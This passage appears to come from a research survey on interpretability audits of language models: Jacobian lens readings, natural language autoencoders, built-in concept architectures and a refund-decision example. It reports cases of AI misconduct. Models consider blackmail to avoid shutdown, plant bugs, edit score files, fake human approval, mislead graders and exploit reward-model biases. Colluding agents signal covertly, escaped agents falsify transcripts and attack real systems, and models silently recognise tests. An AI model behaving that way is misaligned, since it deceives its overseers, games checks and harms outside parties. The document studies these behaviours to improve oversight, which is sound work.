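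Sood, in *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, found that at least some of this information is available. Sood asked two smaller open models survey questions with and without pressure towards one option, such as a user's stated preference or a claim that most people chose it. A simple classifier then tried to recover three facts from the words of the NLA descriptions. On the survey questions, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

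| Fact to recover | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Which option the pressure favoured, where measurable | 0.814–0.922 |
| Which answer the model gave | At least 0.980 |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.577–0.601 |

The descriptions therefore identified the pressure and the answer but contained little about the connection between them. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.06 to 0.28 higher at recovering that connection. On one dataset, a probe using a single dimension scored 0.765, compared with 0.577 for the descriptions. Scores were much higher on a separate sycophancy dataset (0.829–0.920), but it contained only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have helped the classifier.

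Sood also tested whether training rewarded the verbaliser for mentioning the connection. Adding a true sentence about whether the user's opinion had changed the model's answer improved reconstruction no more than adding its opposite. This directly demonstrates Šekrst and Geld's point, at least for these two NLAs. The classifier counted words and short phrases, so it could have missed a subtler message. Using a language model as judge did not solve this problem, because it failed to detect a word that Sood had inserted in every description of a changed answer and in no others.

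Karvonen and colleagues tested the same question on more natural behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30. They collected many such edits, including some that made little difference, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict which would change the behaviour. Opus saw the transcript and, in some trials, could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder.

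None of the tools improved its predictions. Across different settings for Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004. The outputs usually mentioned both the feature that mattered and the resulting behaviour. Sentences can express causal relations that lists of words can't, but the NLA explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The researchers did not allow interventions on the activations, so the result concerns only what a reader can learn from the descriptions.

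### Tying a sentence to a cause

Šekrst and Geld propose that auditors report what identifies an activation separately from what supposedly explains its role. Auditors would label the explanation a hypothesis until it passed an intervention test, and would report how often the NLA makes claims that can be shown to be false by checking the text. They suggest treating that rate as a lower bound on the error rate for claims about the model's processing. This is a sensible warning, though the error rate for those claims could be lower.

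They recommend testing an explanation by editing one clause at a time. Suppose an NLA produces "the request mentions a lethal dose, and the model refuses because it expects a test". The auditor changes only the reason, to "because the dose is dangerous", and reconstructs the activation from each version. If the reconstructions are the same, the score does not support the claim that the model expects a test. If they differ, the auditor can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the sentence predicts.

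A successful edit is a steering result, so it wouldn't show that the same state produced the original refusal. To test that, the auditor should also remove the "test" part of the original activation, leave "danger" in place, and check whether the refusal disappears. The usual controls also apply, such as an equally large edit to an irrelevant clause and a rival description like "the prompt looks artificial".

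The auditor can also run a check that doesn't depend on the NLA by writing two new versions of the prompt. The first keeps the lethal dose but removes the signs of a test, and the second keeps those signs but makes the dose safe. If the model refuses because it expects a test, it should answer the first and refuse the second. If it refuses because of the danger, it should do the reverse.

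## What audits using these readings have found

Anthropic has used the Jacobian lens (J-lens) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to audit its Claude models. In most of these audits, researchers read an internal state and then looked for other evidence that the reading was right. In a few, they also changed the state to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

### The blackmail test

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an assistant with access to a company's email. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to decommission the assistant that day. The model could threaten to reveal the affair, but it never tried in 180 ordinary runs. It might have refrained because blackmail is wrong or because it recognised that it was being tested.

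Gurnee and colleagues first read the J-lens at selected positions before the model replied. At the emails about the affair, the lens returned "leverage", "scandal" and "black", the first token of "blackmail". At the decommissioning announcement, it returned "threat", "survival" and "shutdown". But early in the prompt, it had also returned "fake" and "fictional".

These words fit more than one explanation. The model may have been considering blackmail, or it may only have noticed where the story was heading. "Fake" may have held the model back, or it may have had no effect, just as "Spanish" had no effect on how a Claude model continued a Spanish passage.

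The researchers chose 28 tokens related to artificiality, such as "fake", "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock". They ablated the directions for these tokens at every position in the workspace layers and sampled 30 responses to each of six versions of the scenario.

| | Unmodified model | Words for artificiality ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that stated the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Responses that attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

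The first row is expected, because removing the directions that dispose a model to write "fake" or "scenario" should make it write them less. The second row is more informative. None of the removed words concerns threats or shutdown, so the increase in blackmail doesn't follow from how the lens is defined. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because if the ablation made no difference and the responses were independent, all 13 attempts would fall in the ablated half only about once in 10,000 times. Something the researchers removed had been helping to prevent blackmail, and they could not have learned this from the readings alone.

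It is less clear what that something was. "Fake" could also express a suspicion that the emails were forged, which would be a good reason not to act on them even outside a test. The ablation may also have impaired the model's general judgement. The researchers compared the ablated model only with an unmodified one, which doesn't rule this out. Ablating 28 equally active words on another subject would test it.

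The model also wrote out its reasoning before acting, so the ablation may have worked by changing what it wrote, as Nanda warned. Researchers could test this by keeping the ablation in place and inserting "this is a test" into the written reasoning. If the blackmail then stopped, that would show the written remark is enough to prevent it.

The model still declined in 167 of the 180 ablated runs, usually on ethical grounds, so test recognition was not the only thing restraining it. The result supports only the conclusion that representations along these directions contributed to Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in this scenario. Its good behaviour here therefore doesn't show that it would never attempt blackmail in a real situation. The 7% rate under ablation isn't an estimate of real behaviour either, because a model with these words removed may behave differently from an intact model that believes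 a situation is real.

### Suspicious words in Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated auditor invited the model to search for anything that interested it. The auditor then gave it invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Opus 4.5 ignored them and reported made-up research progress. Within the false results, the J-lens returned "fake", "injection", "prompt" and "fraud".

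Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it took them for a prompt injection. The words support well the claim that the model took the results for an injection, but the researchers did not test by intervention whether this caused the omission.

They also applied the lens to four cases from the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6:

| What the model did | What the lens returned |
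|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug, then planted one and presented it as a discovery | "Panic" as it changed course, then "fake" at the word "add" |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system being scored | "Manipulation" as it typed the false values |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the right value without saying so | "Hiding" at the tool call, then "secret" after the wrong output |
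| Had another agent approve an action, then presented this as a person's approval | "Fake" and "fraud" as it wrote the message, then "unsafe" as it acted |

When the model planted the bug, "fake" appeared before the model had written anything about deception, so the lens wasn't repeating the model's text. This is useful evidence that the false bug report wasn't an honest mistake. The word "hiding" is weaker evidence of bad intent. It appeared before the tool had returned anything, and the researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

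Researchers took the word "fake" to mean an artificial scenario in the blackmail test, forged search results in Opus 4.5, and the model's own fabrication in Opus 4.6. They chose each meaning from context and did not intervene on the word in either Opus model. An auditor would also need to know how often "fake" and "panic" appear in honest coding sessions before treating them as warning signs.

### Two models with known flaws

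Tests on model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, can show whether a reading detects the flaw. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to one from MacDiarmid and colleagues that had learned reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training by cheating. They compared four checkpoints, or saved versions, from different stages of its training:

| Checkpoint | Deception-related words in the J-lens |
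|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | Essentially none |
| After training on documents that described ways to cheat at coding | Already common |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | More common |
| After safety training, which only partly corrected it | Less common, but still present |

The researchers used 40 ordinary coding prompts, half asking for a function for the user's own system and half showing a test that the code had to pass. They counted words such as "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" among the lens's top ten. The difference was clearest when they made the reply begin with "I". On a request to check credit card numbers, the baseline's words included "code" and "request", while the other three checkpoints' words included "secretly" and "deliberately".

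The second checkpoint makes these results harder to interpret because it had been trained on text about cheating but had not yet been through the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. The words may therefore reflect a model's training text rather than an intention to cheat, so they could give an early warning or a false alarm. The lens also detected nothing on prompts unrelated to coding, so an auditor who tested only general conversation would have missed the signal.

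The second model organism, from Marks and colleagues, had a hidden objective. It had learned that reward models, which score answers during training, share biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. It exploited these biases and concealed that it did so.

"Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the flawed model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared in a baseline model without the objective. The logit lens found neither word in the flawed model, which suggests that the Jacobian correction mattered here. But the researchers already knew the objective. An auditor who didn't might have overlooked "bias", because most of the other top words were ordinary ones such as "chat" and "assistant".

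The researchers did not pair either detection result with an intervention. They could have ablated "reward" and "bias" while the model wrote a recipe for banana bread, then checked whether the recipe still included chocolate, using unrelated words as a control. Without such a test, an auditor can report that a flawed model contains representations that its baseline lacks, but not that these representations cause the flawed behaviour.

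### NLA readings checked by other methods

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model answered in Russian, and NLA descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian, so that word wasn't the cause. Across five transcripts, each with an answer in a different language, the descriptions repeatedly named that language well before the model used it, and almost never named other foreign languages.

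The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. Finding them is a strong check on the reading because it doesn't rely on the NLA or any other interpretation of activations. Retraining the model without the examples would show whether they caused the problem.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that result. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

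The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much internal features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's 92. The graph supports the explanation of where the answer came from, but it doesn't establish whether the model intended to deceive. In the similar case that Gurnee and colleagues examined, the J-lens returned "secret" as soon as the wrong output appeared, before the model answered. The two tools may therefore suggest different times for when concealment began.

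NLAs also raised concerns about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Instructions for one training task forbade macros, but the model used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True". In the NLA descriptions, this was a way to mislead the task's grader. The output alone showed that the line was false, but the NLA descriptions were the only direct evidence of the motive. The follow-up experiment on odd and even numbers supports this interpretation only indirectly, because it used Opus 4.6 in an artificial setting.

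### How often does a model silently recognise a test?

In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and didn't mention a test, but an NLA description included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing test recognition if a grader found it in any of the 50 descriptions.

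Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model recognised that it was being tested in 16% of runs in an evaluation for destructive actions during coding, though its output never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test.

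Nobody can compare these figures with what the model really believed, so the researchers tried to change that belief to see whether the figures changed too. They steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measured rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to seem more realistic, and the rate fell or stayed the same on all eleven.

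The rewriting is a weaker check because it also removed visible signs of a test, such as the lettered options of an exam question. An NLA that merely recovered the prompt's style would have given the same result. The steering experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same, but it shows that the NLA can detect an added representation, not that the model would have formed one by itself.

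The percentages also depend heavily on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the share of transcripts counted by mistake would be

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%.

A 0.6% chance per description would produce 26%. The measure can also miss test recognition. On the blackmail evaluation, it detected recognition less often than the model's written reasoning showed it, apparently because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

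Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing evaluations, not for estimating how strongly a model believes it is being tested. Their experiments also tracked changes in the NLA's output, so they don't show whether silent recognition affected the model's behaviour.

### A benchmark for automated auditors

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden objective from Marks and colleagues. It was trained on a fictional University of Oxford paper listing 52 biases of reward models, then learned to secretly exploit 47 of them.

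The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the target and, depending on the trial, use an NLA, use a sparse autoencoder or search the target's training data. To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models, not just list the habits.

Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The success rate was more than four times as high with an NLA, but most investigations that used one still failed.

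NLAs also helped when auditors could search all the training data. They didn't help when auditors could search only the pretraining data, where a simple query for "reward model" quickly found the fictional paper. NLAs mainly helped auditors link a habit to its underlying motive, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

Two features of the setup may have favoured the NLA. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had already located a representation of reward-model bias. At a later layer, NLAs described individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internal states. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but it benefited auditors that had an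 NLA.

The verbaliser also began as a copy of the target, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fictional paper. This weakens any claim that the target was using that knowledge at the moment the NLA described, though it doesn't matter much if the goal is to discover what the target learned in training.

### An outside audit of colluding agents

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) audited an open-weight model without a developer's private access. They applied a published J-lens to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. In their main scenarios, four copies of the model worked on a task, and in some runs two of the copies had private instructions to collude.

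Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluding agents had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in the lens's top ten. With honest instructions, 33 of the same 100 agents did too, which would be a high false-alarm rate. Comparing agents worked better. In 35 of 50 colluding runs, the two colluders shared such a word that neither honest agent had. In 4 of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared such a word that the other two didn't have. But the colluders' instructions told them to work against the task, so the words may reflect those instructions.

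Molinari and Bettineschi ran a causal test on a card-counting task in which one agent used innocent-looking remarks to tell another whether the count was negative, neutral or hot. They swapped the directions for "Negative" and "HOT" in the receiver's activations at every position except the one where it answered. The receiver misread 2% of negative hands as hot without a swap, 30% with an exact swap and 57% with a slightly stronger one. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words at the higher strength left the figure at 2% or less.

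The experiment combines a reading, an intervention and a control, so it supports the conclusion that the receiver decoded the signal partly through these directions. It doesn't show that the words for misrepresentation or remorse affected anything.

The researchers also built a detector that looks for concepts two agents share more with each other than with the other agents. It needs no labelled examples. On the main scenarios, its AUROC averaged 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labels. When the agents had different roles, its AUROC fell to 0.519, close to chance, because honest agents with related roles also shared concepts.

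### Investigations of real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Neither its report nor OpenAI's mentions activations, and METR couldn't query the main model involved.

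The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month while testing Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

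Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation, examined the model's reasoning and asked it questions. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Asking the model directly can't show what it represented when it attacked, because the question may prompt it to reconsider. An auditor could instead use internal readings to look for a representation of the target as real at the moment of the attack, then strengthen that representation to see whether the attacks stopped.

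Anthropic's interpretability team now treats such investigations as a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team has invested significantly in them, citing Anthropic's work on the AISI incident and on four earlier intrusions. He argues that the main question in these cases is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Internal readings are less practical for finding incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for the four intrusions and any others like them. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Describing 50 activations from each of the 481 million transcripts with an NLA, at about 500 tokens per description, would produce about 12 trillion tokens. Researchers would need a less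 compute-intensive scan to choose which transcripts to examine this way.

### Monitors in daily use

Anthropic now also runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

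OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is a set of activation probes. The later layers are a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, after which people respond. Probes suit the first layer because they take little compute to run and only have to pick out cases worth examining.

It is still hard to judge how much such systems miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

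### What an outside auditor needs

To repeat the blackmail experiment, an outside auditor would need the same version of Sonnet 4.5, either as weights or through a service that allows changes to activations. Recorded activations would be enough to check the readings but not to repeat the ablation, because the model has to continue running from the altered state. The auditor would also need the J-lens for each layer, or enough access to compute it from gradients. To repeat an NLA finding, the auditor would need the trained verbaliser and, if the experiment involved editing descriptions, the reconstructor.

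The auditor would also need the six prompts, the ablated layers, the 28 tokens, the sampling settings and the rule for deciding what counted as attempted blackmail. Even small differences can matter, as they did in the experiment on odd and even numbers. The auditor should be free to choose new controls, such as ablating words unrelated to testing. A developer that won't share its weights could run these controls itself, but the auditor would then have to trust its results.

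Outsiders already have good tools for auditing open-weight models. Anthropic has released NLA training code, along with trained NLAs for several of these models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved J-lens that groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. The lens has public code, ready-made versions and an online demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B. Outsiders still depend on developers for access to the most capable closed models.

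That access has often been limited. METR's reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. For the investigation of the four intrusions, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an initial eight weeks, including to transcripts and employees who may share confidential information. Transcripts and interviews can show how a developer reached a finding, but an outsider can't use them to repeat an ablation.

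Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host independent evaluators and give them access to processes, systems and data comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside developers and test specific claims, such as that monitors cover all internal uses of a model. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

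The six companies' agreement to hire external auditors doesn't by itself give the auditors access to activations. Developers can also withhold a model from a particular evaluator, as Anthropic did with its latest Claude model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Evaluators embedded under Anthropic's plan could repeat an experiment like the blackmail ablation if "comparable" access includes permission to change a model's activations as well as read them.

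## Built-in and recovered concepts compared

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to decide refund requests. A customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked 12 days ago. The shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days, but the model refuses. The customer's English is imperfect, and an auditor wants to know whether that influenced the decision. The auditor can learn different things depending on whether the model has built-in concepts or the auditor has to recover them.

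### One refusal, two investigations

In a model with built-in concepts, the auditor can list everything that raises or lowers the score for "approve". The model approves when these effects add up to more than zero.

| Part of the computation | Concept score | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged goods | 0.9 | +4 | +3.6 |
| Late request | 0.1 | −3 | −0.3 |
| Fraud | 0.6 | −5 | −3.0 |
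| Unexplained remainder | | | −0.8 |

The total is −0.5, so the model refuses. If the auditor sets "fraud" to 0 and changes nothing else, the total becomes 2.5 and the model approves. Removing only the remainder gives 0.3, which also reverses the decision. The auditor can truthfully report that the fraud score caused the refusal, although the unnamed remainder was just as necessary.

The auditor then rewrites the request in fluent English without changing the facts. The fraud score falls to 0.3, the total rises to 1.0, and the model approves. So the customer's English affected the decision through the fraud score. The scores appear only after the last layer, so they don't show how the English affected the fraud score. The model may have inferred that the customer was foreign and treated this as suspicious, or it may have matched the phrasing to scam emails without inferring anything about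 the customer.

Now suppose the shop uses an ordinary model. The auditor applies the J-lens at the end of the request and finds "broken" and "foreign" in the middle layers, then "scam" a few layers later. An NLA describes the same position as a complaint from a non-native speaker that may be a scam. These readings suggest the step that the concept scores could not show. The auditor still has to test them, because readable words sometimes have no effect on the output. Swapping "foreign" for "local" removes "scam" from the later layers, and the model approves the request. When the auditor repeats the swap with "scam" clamped at its original reading, the model refuses again, which suggests that "foreign" acts mainly through "scam".

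The auditor tries the swap on 20 similar refusals. The swap reverses 13 of them, while swapping two unrelated words reverses one. The other seven refusals may have different causes, or the lens's direction for "foreign" may not match the model's own closely enough for the swap to work. With built-in concepts, the auditor knew that the unnamed part contributed −0.8. The lens doesn't provide that figure, so the auditor can't say how much of any refusal the recovered words leave out.

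### Five points of comparison

| | Built-in concepts | Recovered concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the vocabulary | The developer, usually with a language model's help | The tool: single tokens for the J-lens, free text for an NLA |
| Causal link to the output | Guaranteed for the arithmetic, measured for the meaning | Measured for each behaviour |
| What remains unnamed | The remainder, and the computation before the concept layer | Most of an activation, for the J-lens, and anything the tool can't express |
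| Cost | New training and large-scale labelling, with some loss of capability | No loss to the model, but effort for each tool and each test |
| Use on the strongest deployed models | No known example | Yes, with the developer's access |

A developer may not deliberately choose every concept in a model's vocabulary. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B's concepts from tags written by an open-weight model, Mistral-Small. It chose Mistral-Small largely for its reliable formatting, since a 1% error rate would have spoiled nearly half a million annotations. The tags covered purpose and tone as well as subject, so a list made this way might include "non-native English". It would be less likely to include "the model suspects this customer", because that describes the model reading the text rather than the text itself.

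*Concepts from Representations* (2026) combines the two routes for images. It starts with CLIP, an already trained model that relates images to text, and uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from CLIP's image encoder. A language model that can also process images then names each concept from the images that activate it most, and the concepts form a bottleneck for a classifier. This avoids requiring concepts that CLIP doesn't distinguish, but the names are still guesses made after training.

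The causal guarantee in the table doesn't ensure that changing a concept affects the output in the way its name implies. *Measuring What Matters* corrected concepts in several bottleneck models that classify images. With every automatically generated concept list, every model became less accurate after the corrections. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when the researchers instead replaced each concept score with the model's own yes-or-no answer, which corrected nothing. They conclude that the models had relied on extra information in the scores, a case of leakage. Because these models classify images, the result doesn't settle what would happen in Steerling-8B, although its concept list was also produced automatically.

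Recovered concepts start without a guarantee. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that even when experiments establish local causal effects, combining them into a general account of the model's behaviour is hard. The auditor in the refund case has this problem, because 13 reversed refusals do not yet describe how the model applies the shop's refund policy in general.

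*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) takes a step towards such a description by measuring how a model's decisions change as researchers steer a concept by different amounts. The auditor could gradually strengthen "foreign" across a thousand refund requests and plot the approval rate. When the researchers used steering vectors from different sources, the method gave more consistent bias scores than a comparison based only on inputs and outputs. The researchers did not establish exactly what each vector encodes, so a vector for "foreign" might also make the customer seem poor or angry.

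Guide Labs expects the concept module to take up a smaller share of larger models. It accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the company calculates that it would account for less than 1% in a frontier-sized model with the same settings. These figures leave out the work of annotating more than a trillion tokens, and a frontier developer would also have to commit to the design before an expensive training run. The company says its approach can also work in finetuning, though with weaker guarantees. That would make it easier to adopt for existing models.

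### Are several checkpoints the minimum?

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that recovery tools are inadequate for models that take actions with irreversible consequences. Yang holds that an auditable language model needs, at minimum, several checkpoints inside its computation. People must be able to read each checkpoint without a separate tool, and changing its value must necessarily affect what follows.

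Yang also uses a refund request as an example, with a checkpoint at the refund amount. An auditor could catch a $400 refund for a $40 kettle before the shop paid it. For the cracked kettle, the same checkpoint would presumably show $0, and the auditor would need an earlier checkpoint, such as "suspected fraud", to find out why.

Yang reaches this minimum by ruling out weaker requirements. One premise is that recovery tools come too late because they produce a readable state only once the output exists. This is wrong about the J-lens, which researchers compute beforehand and can apply with little computation, so a monitor could read "scam" before the model produced a word. The premise fits an NLA better, since its description may take 500 tokens to write, but the shop could delay its reply until the description was ready.

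Another premise is that written reasoning isn't enough, because it may not reflect the internal computation, and an auditor can use it only to reject a bad step, not to trace the cause. The evidence that models omit their reasons supports this. Yang also argues that a single checkpoint isn't enough, since it shows only one point in a computation with many steps. The refund case supports this argument, because two quite different routes could have produced the fraud score of 0.6.

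Yang's own support for the point about single checkpoints is weaker. Yang cites Basu and colleagues, who tried and failed to correct medical errors in models including Steerling-8B. But they didn't test a model with several checkpoints, and most corrections also failed in Qwen, which has none. Yang also cites a theorem by Poggio that simple steps, linked in a graph without loops, can compute any efficiently computable function. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set of steps exists, but not that a trained model uses those steps or that people would recognise them as concepts.

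Yang argues that auditors shouldn't demand more because making the whole model readable would reduce its capacity. If every direction had to carry a separate concept without interference, the model would lose the benefit of superposition and could hold only about as many concepts as it has dimensions. The geometry is correct, but the argument holds only if models also rely heavily on superposition, which researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire now dispute.

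Even if all the premises held, several checkpoints might not be enough. A model could let each checkpoint influence its answer while sending most of the relevant information around it. Yang's definition requires the checkpoints to have effects but doesn't limit this bypass. In the refund case, a remainder of only −0.8 decided the outcome. Belay's small networks allowed no bypass, but they performed a four-number calculation whose steps the researcher already knew.

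Yang proposes to build the checkpoints from symbols. NLProlog, for example, writes proof steps as logical statements and uses a neural network to judge whether two words are similar. Yang acknowledges that nobody has a symbolic vocabulary broad enough for a general-purpose language model. Cyc, a project that tried to write one by hand, began in the 1980s and has since paused. Yang's argument gives a good reason to want more than one named state along the way, but no large model yet has them by design.

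### Many ways to divide an activation

Guide Labs makes a different argument for building concepts in. An activation can be split into directions in infinitely many ways, and the company says there is no ground truth for choosing among them. A tool that recovers concepts from a finished model therefore can't fully resolve this ambiguity without strong assumptions.

The mathematical part is correct. In the J-space example, the same activation could be written either as a mixture of "danger" and "medicine" or as a multiple of "poison" alone.

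Experiments can still favour one description over the other. Suppose that changing the amount of "danger" never affects a refusal, while changing the amount of "medicine" reverses it. Then "medicine" matches what the rest of the network uses, and "poison" mixes it with something irrelevant to this decision. But experiments may not narrow the choice to one description. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that passed every swap test in the same tiny network.

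The argument also assumes that building concepts in removes the ambiguity, but it does so only for the vocabulary. "Fraud" has a label and a fixed place in the model before training ends. This helps an auditor compare two versions of the shop's model, because both will have a score called "fraud". However, two training runs could attach different hidden information to that score, and the same activation could be divided differently between labelled concepts, discovered concepts and the remainder. Steerling-8B has about three times as many discovered concepts as labelled ones, and the meanings of the discovered ones are not fixed beforehand.

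Guide Labs describes a related problem in its technical report. Models with the same accuracy can work differently inside, so explanations of their outputs may contradict each other. Guide Labs suggests that a shared list of concepts makes explanations more stable from one training run to the next. But some of this instability is informative in an audit. If one version of the refund model refuses because of the customer's English and another because of the date, their explanations should differ.

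### Sparse autoencoders and their setbacks

The ambiguity has caused the most trouble for sparse autoencoders, for years one of the main tools for recovering concepts. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, V, and describes each activation h by a list of strengths, u:

h ≈ V u, with most entries of u equal to zero.

Training balances the accuracy of the reconstruction against the number of directions used. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, usually from the inputs that activate it most. Nobody has to specify the features in advance. Some have been striking, such as those Guide Labs mentions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for emotional states.

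The reconstructions lose a lot, however. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that when researchers replace the activations at a single layer with a sparse autoencoder's version of them, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. The estimate is extrapolated from scaling curves and describes the autoencoders of 2024. An auditor can avoid the damage by adding back whatever the reconstruction missed, but that brings back an unnamed remainder, much like Steerling-8B's.

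Even accurate reconstruction wouldn't show that an autoencoder had found the model's own features. Guide Labs cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produced different sets of features. They also found that random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on tests of detecting and editing concepts. If random directions do as well as trained ones, success on those tests is little evidence that the trained features are the model's own.

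Sparse autoencoders also gave disappointing results on practical tasks. In 2025, Kramár and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on such tasks and made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Basu and colleagues later tried to correct Qwen's medical errors by changing sparse autoencoder features, without success.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the wider change that followed, as the team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, points to Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components, but that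 its priorities have also shifted substantially over the past year.

These setbacks count against complete inventories of a model's concepts more than against recovery itself. Steering needs only one good direction, and the J-lens and NLAs can help even if they miss most of what an activation holds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so, though nobody had put "recognises a test" on a list before training. An auditor of the refund model could likewise find "foreign" without suspecting it beforehand. With a built-in list, the concept would have to be on the list already, or someone would have to name it among the discovered concepts.

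### Could a model's own neurons be the concepts?

Both routes assume that a model's existing parts have no useful names. Several researchers challenged this in autumn 2026. A transformer layer contains a block of neurons, each of which produces one number per token. The neuron multiplies this number by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the residual stream:

contribution of neuron i = activation of neuron i × output direction of neuron i.

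Like a built-in concept, a neuron is part of the computation, but researchers have to work out its name after training. If the names were good enough, auditors wouldn't need a new architecture or a separately trained set of features.

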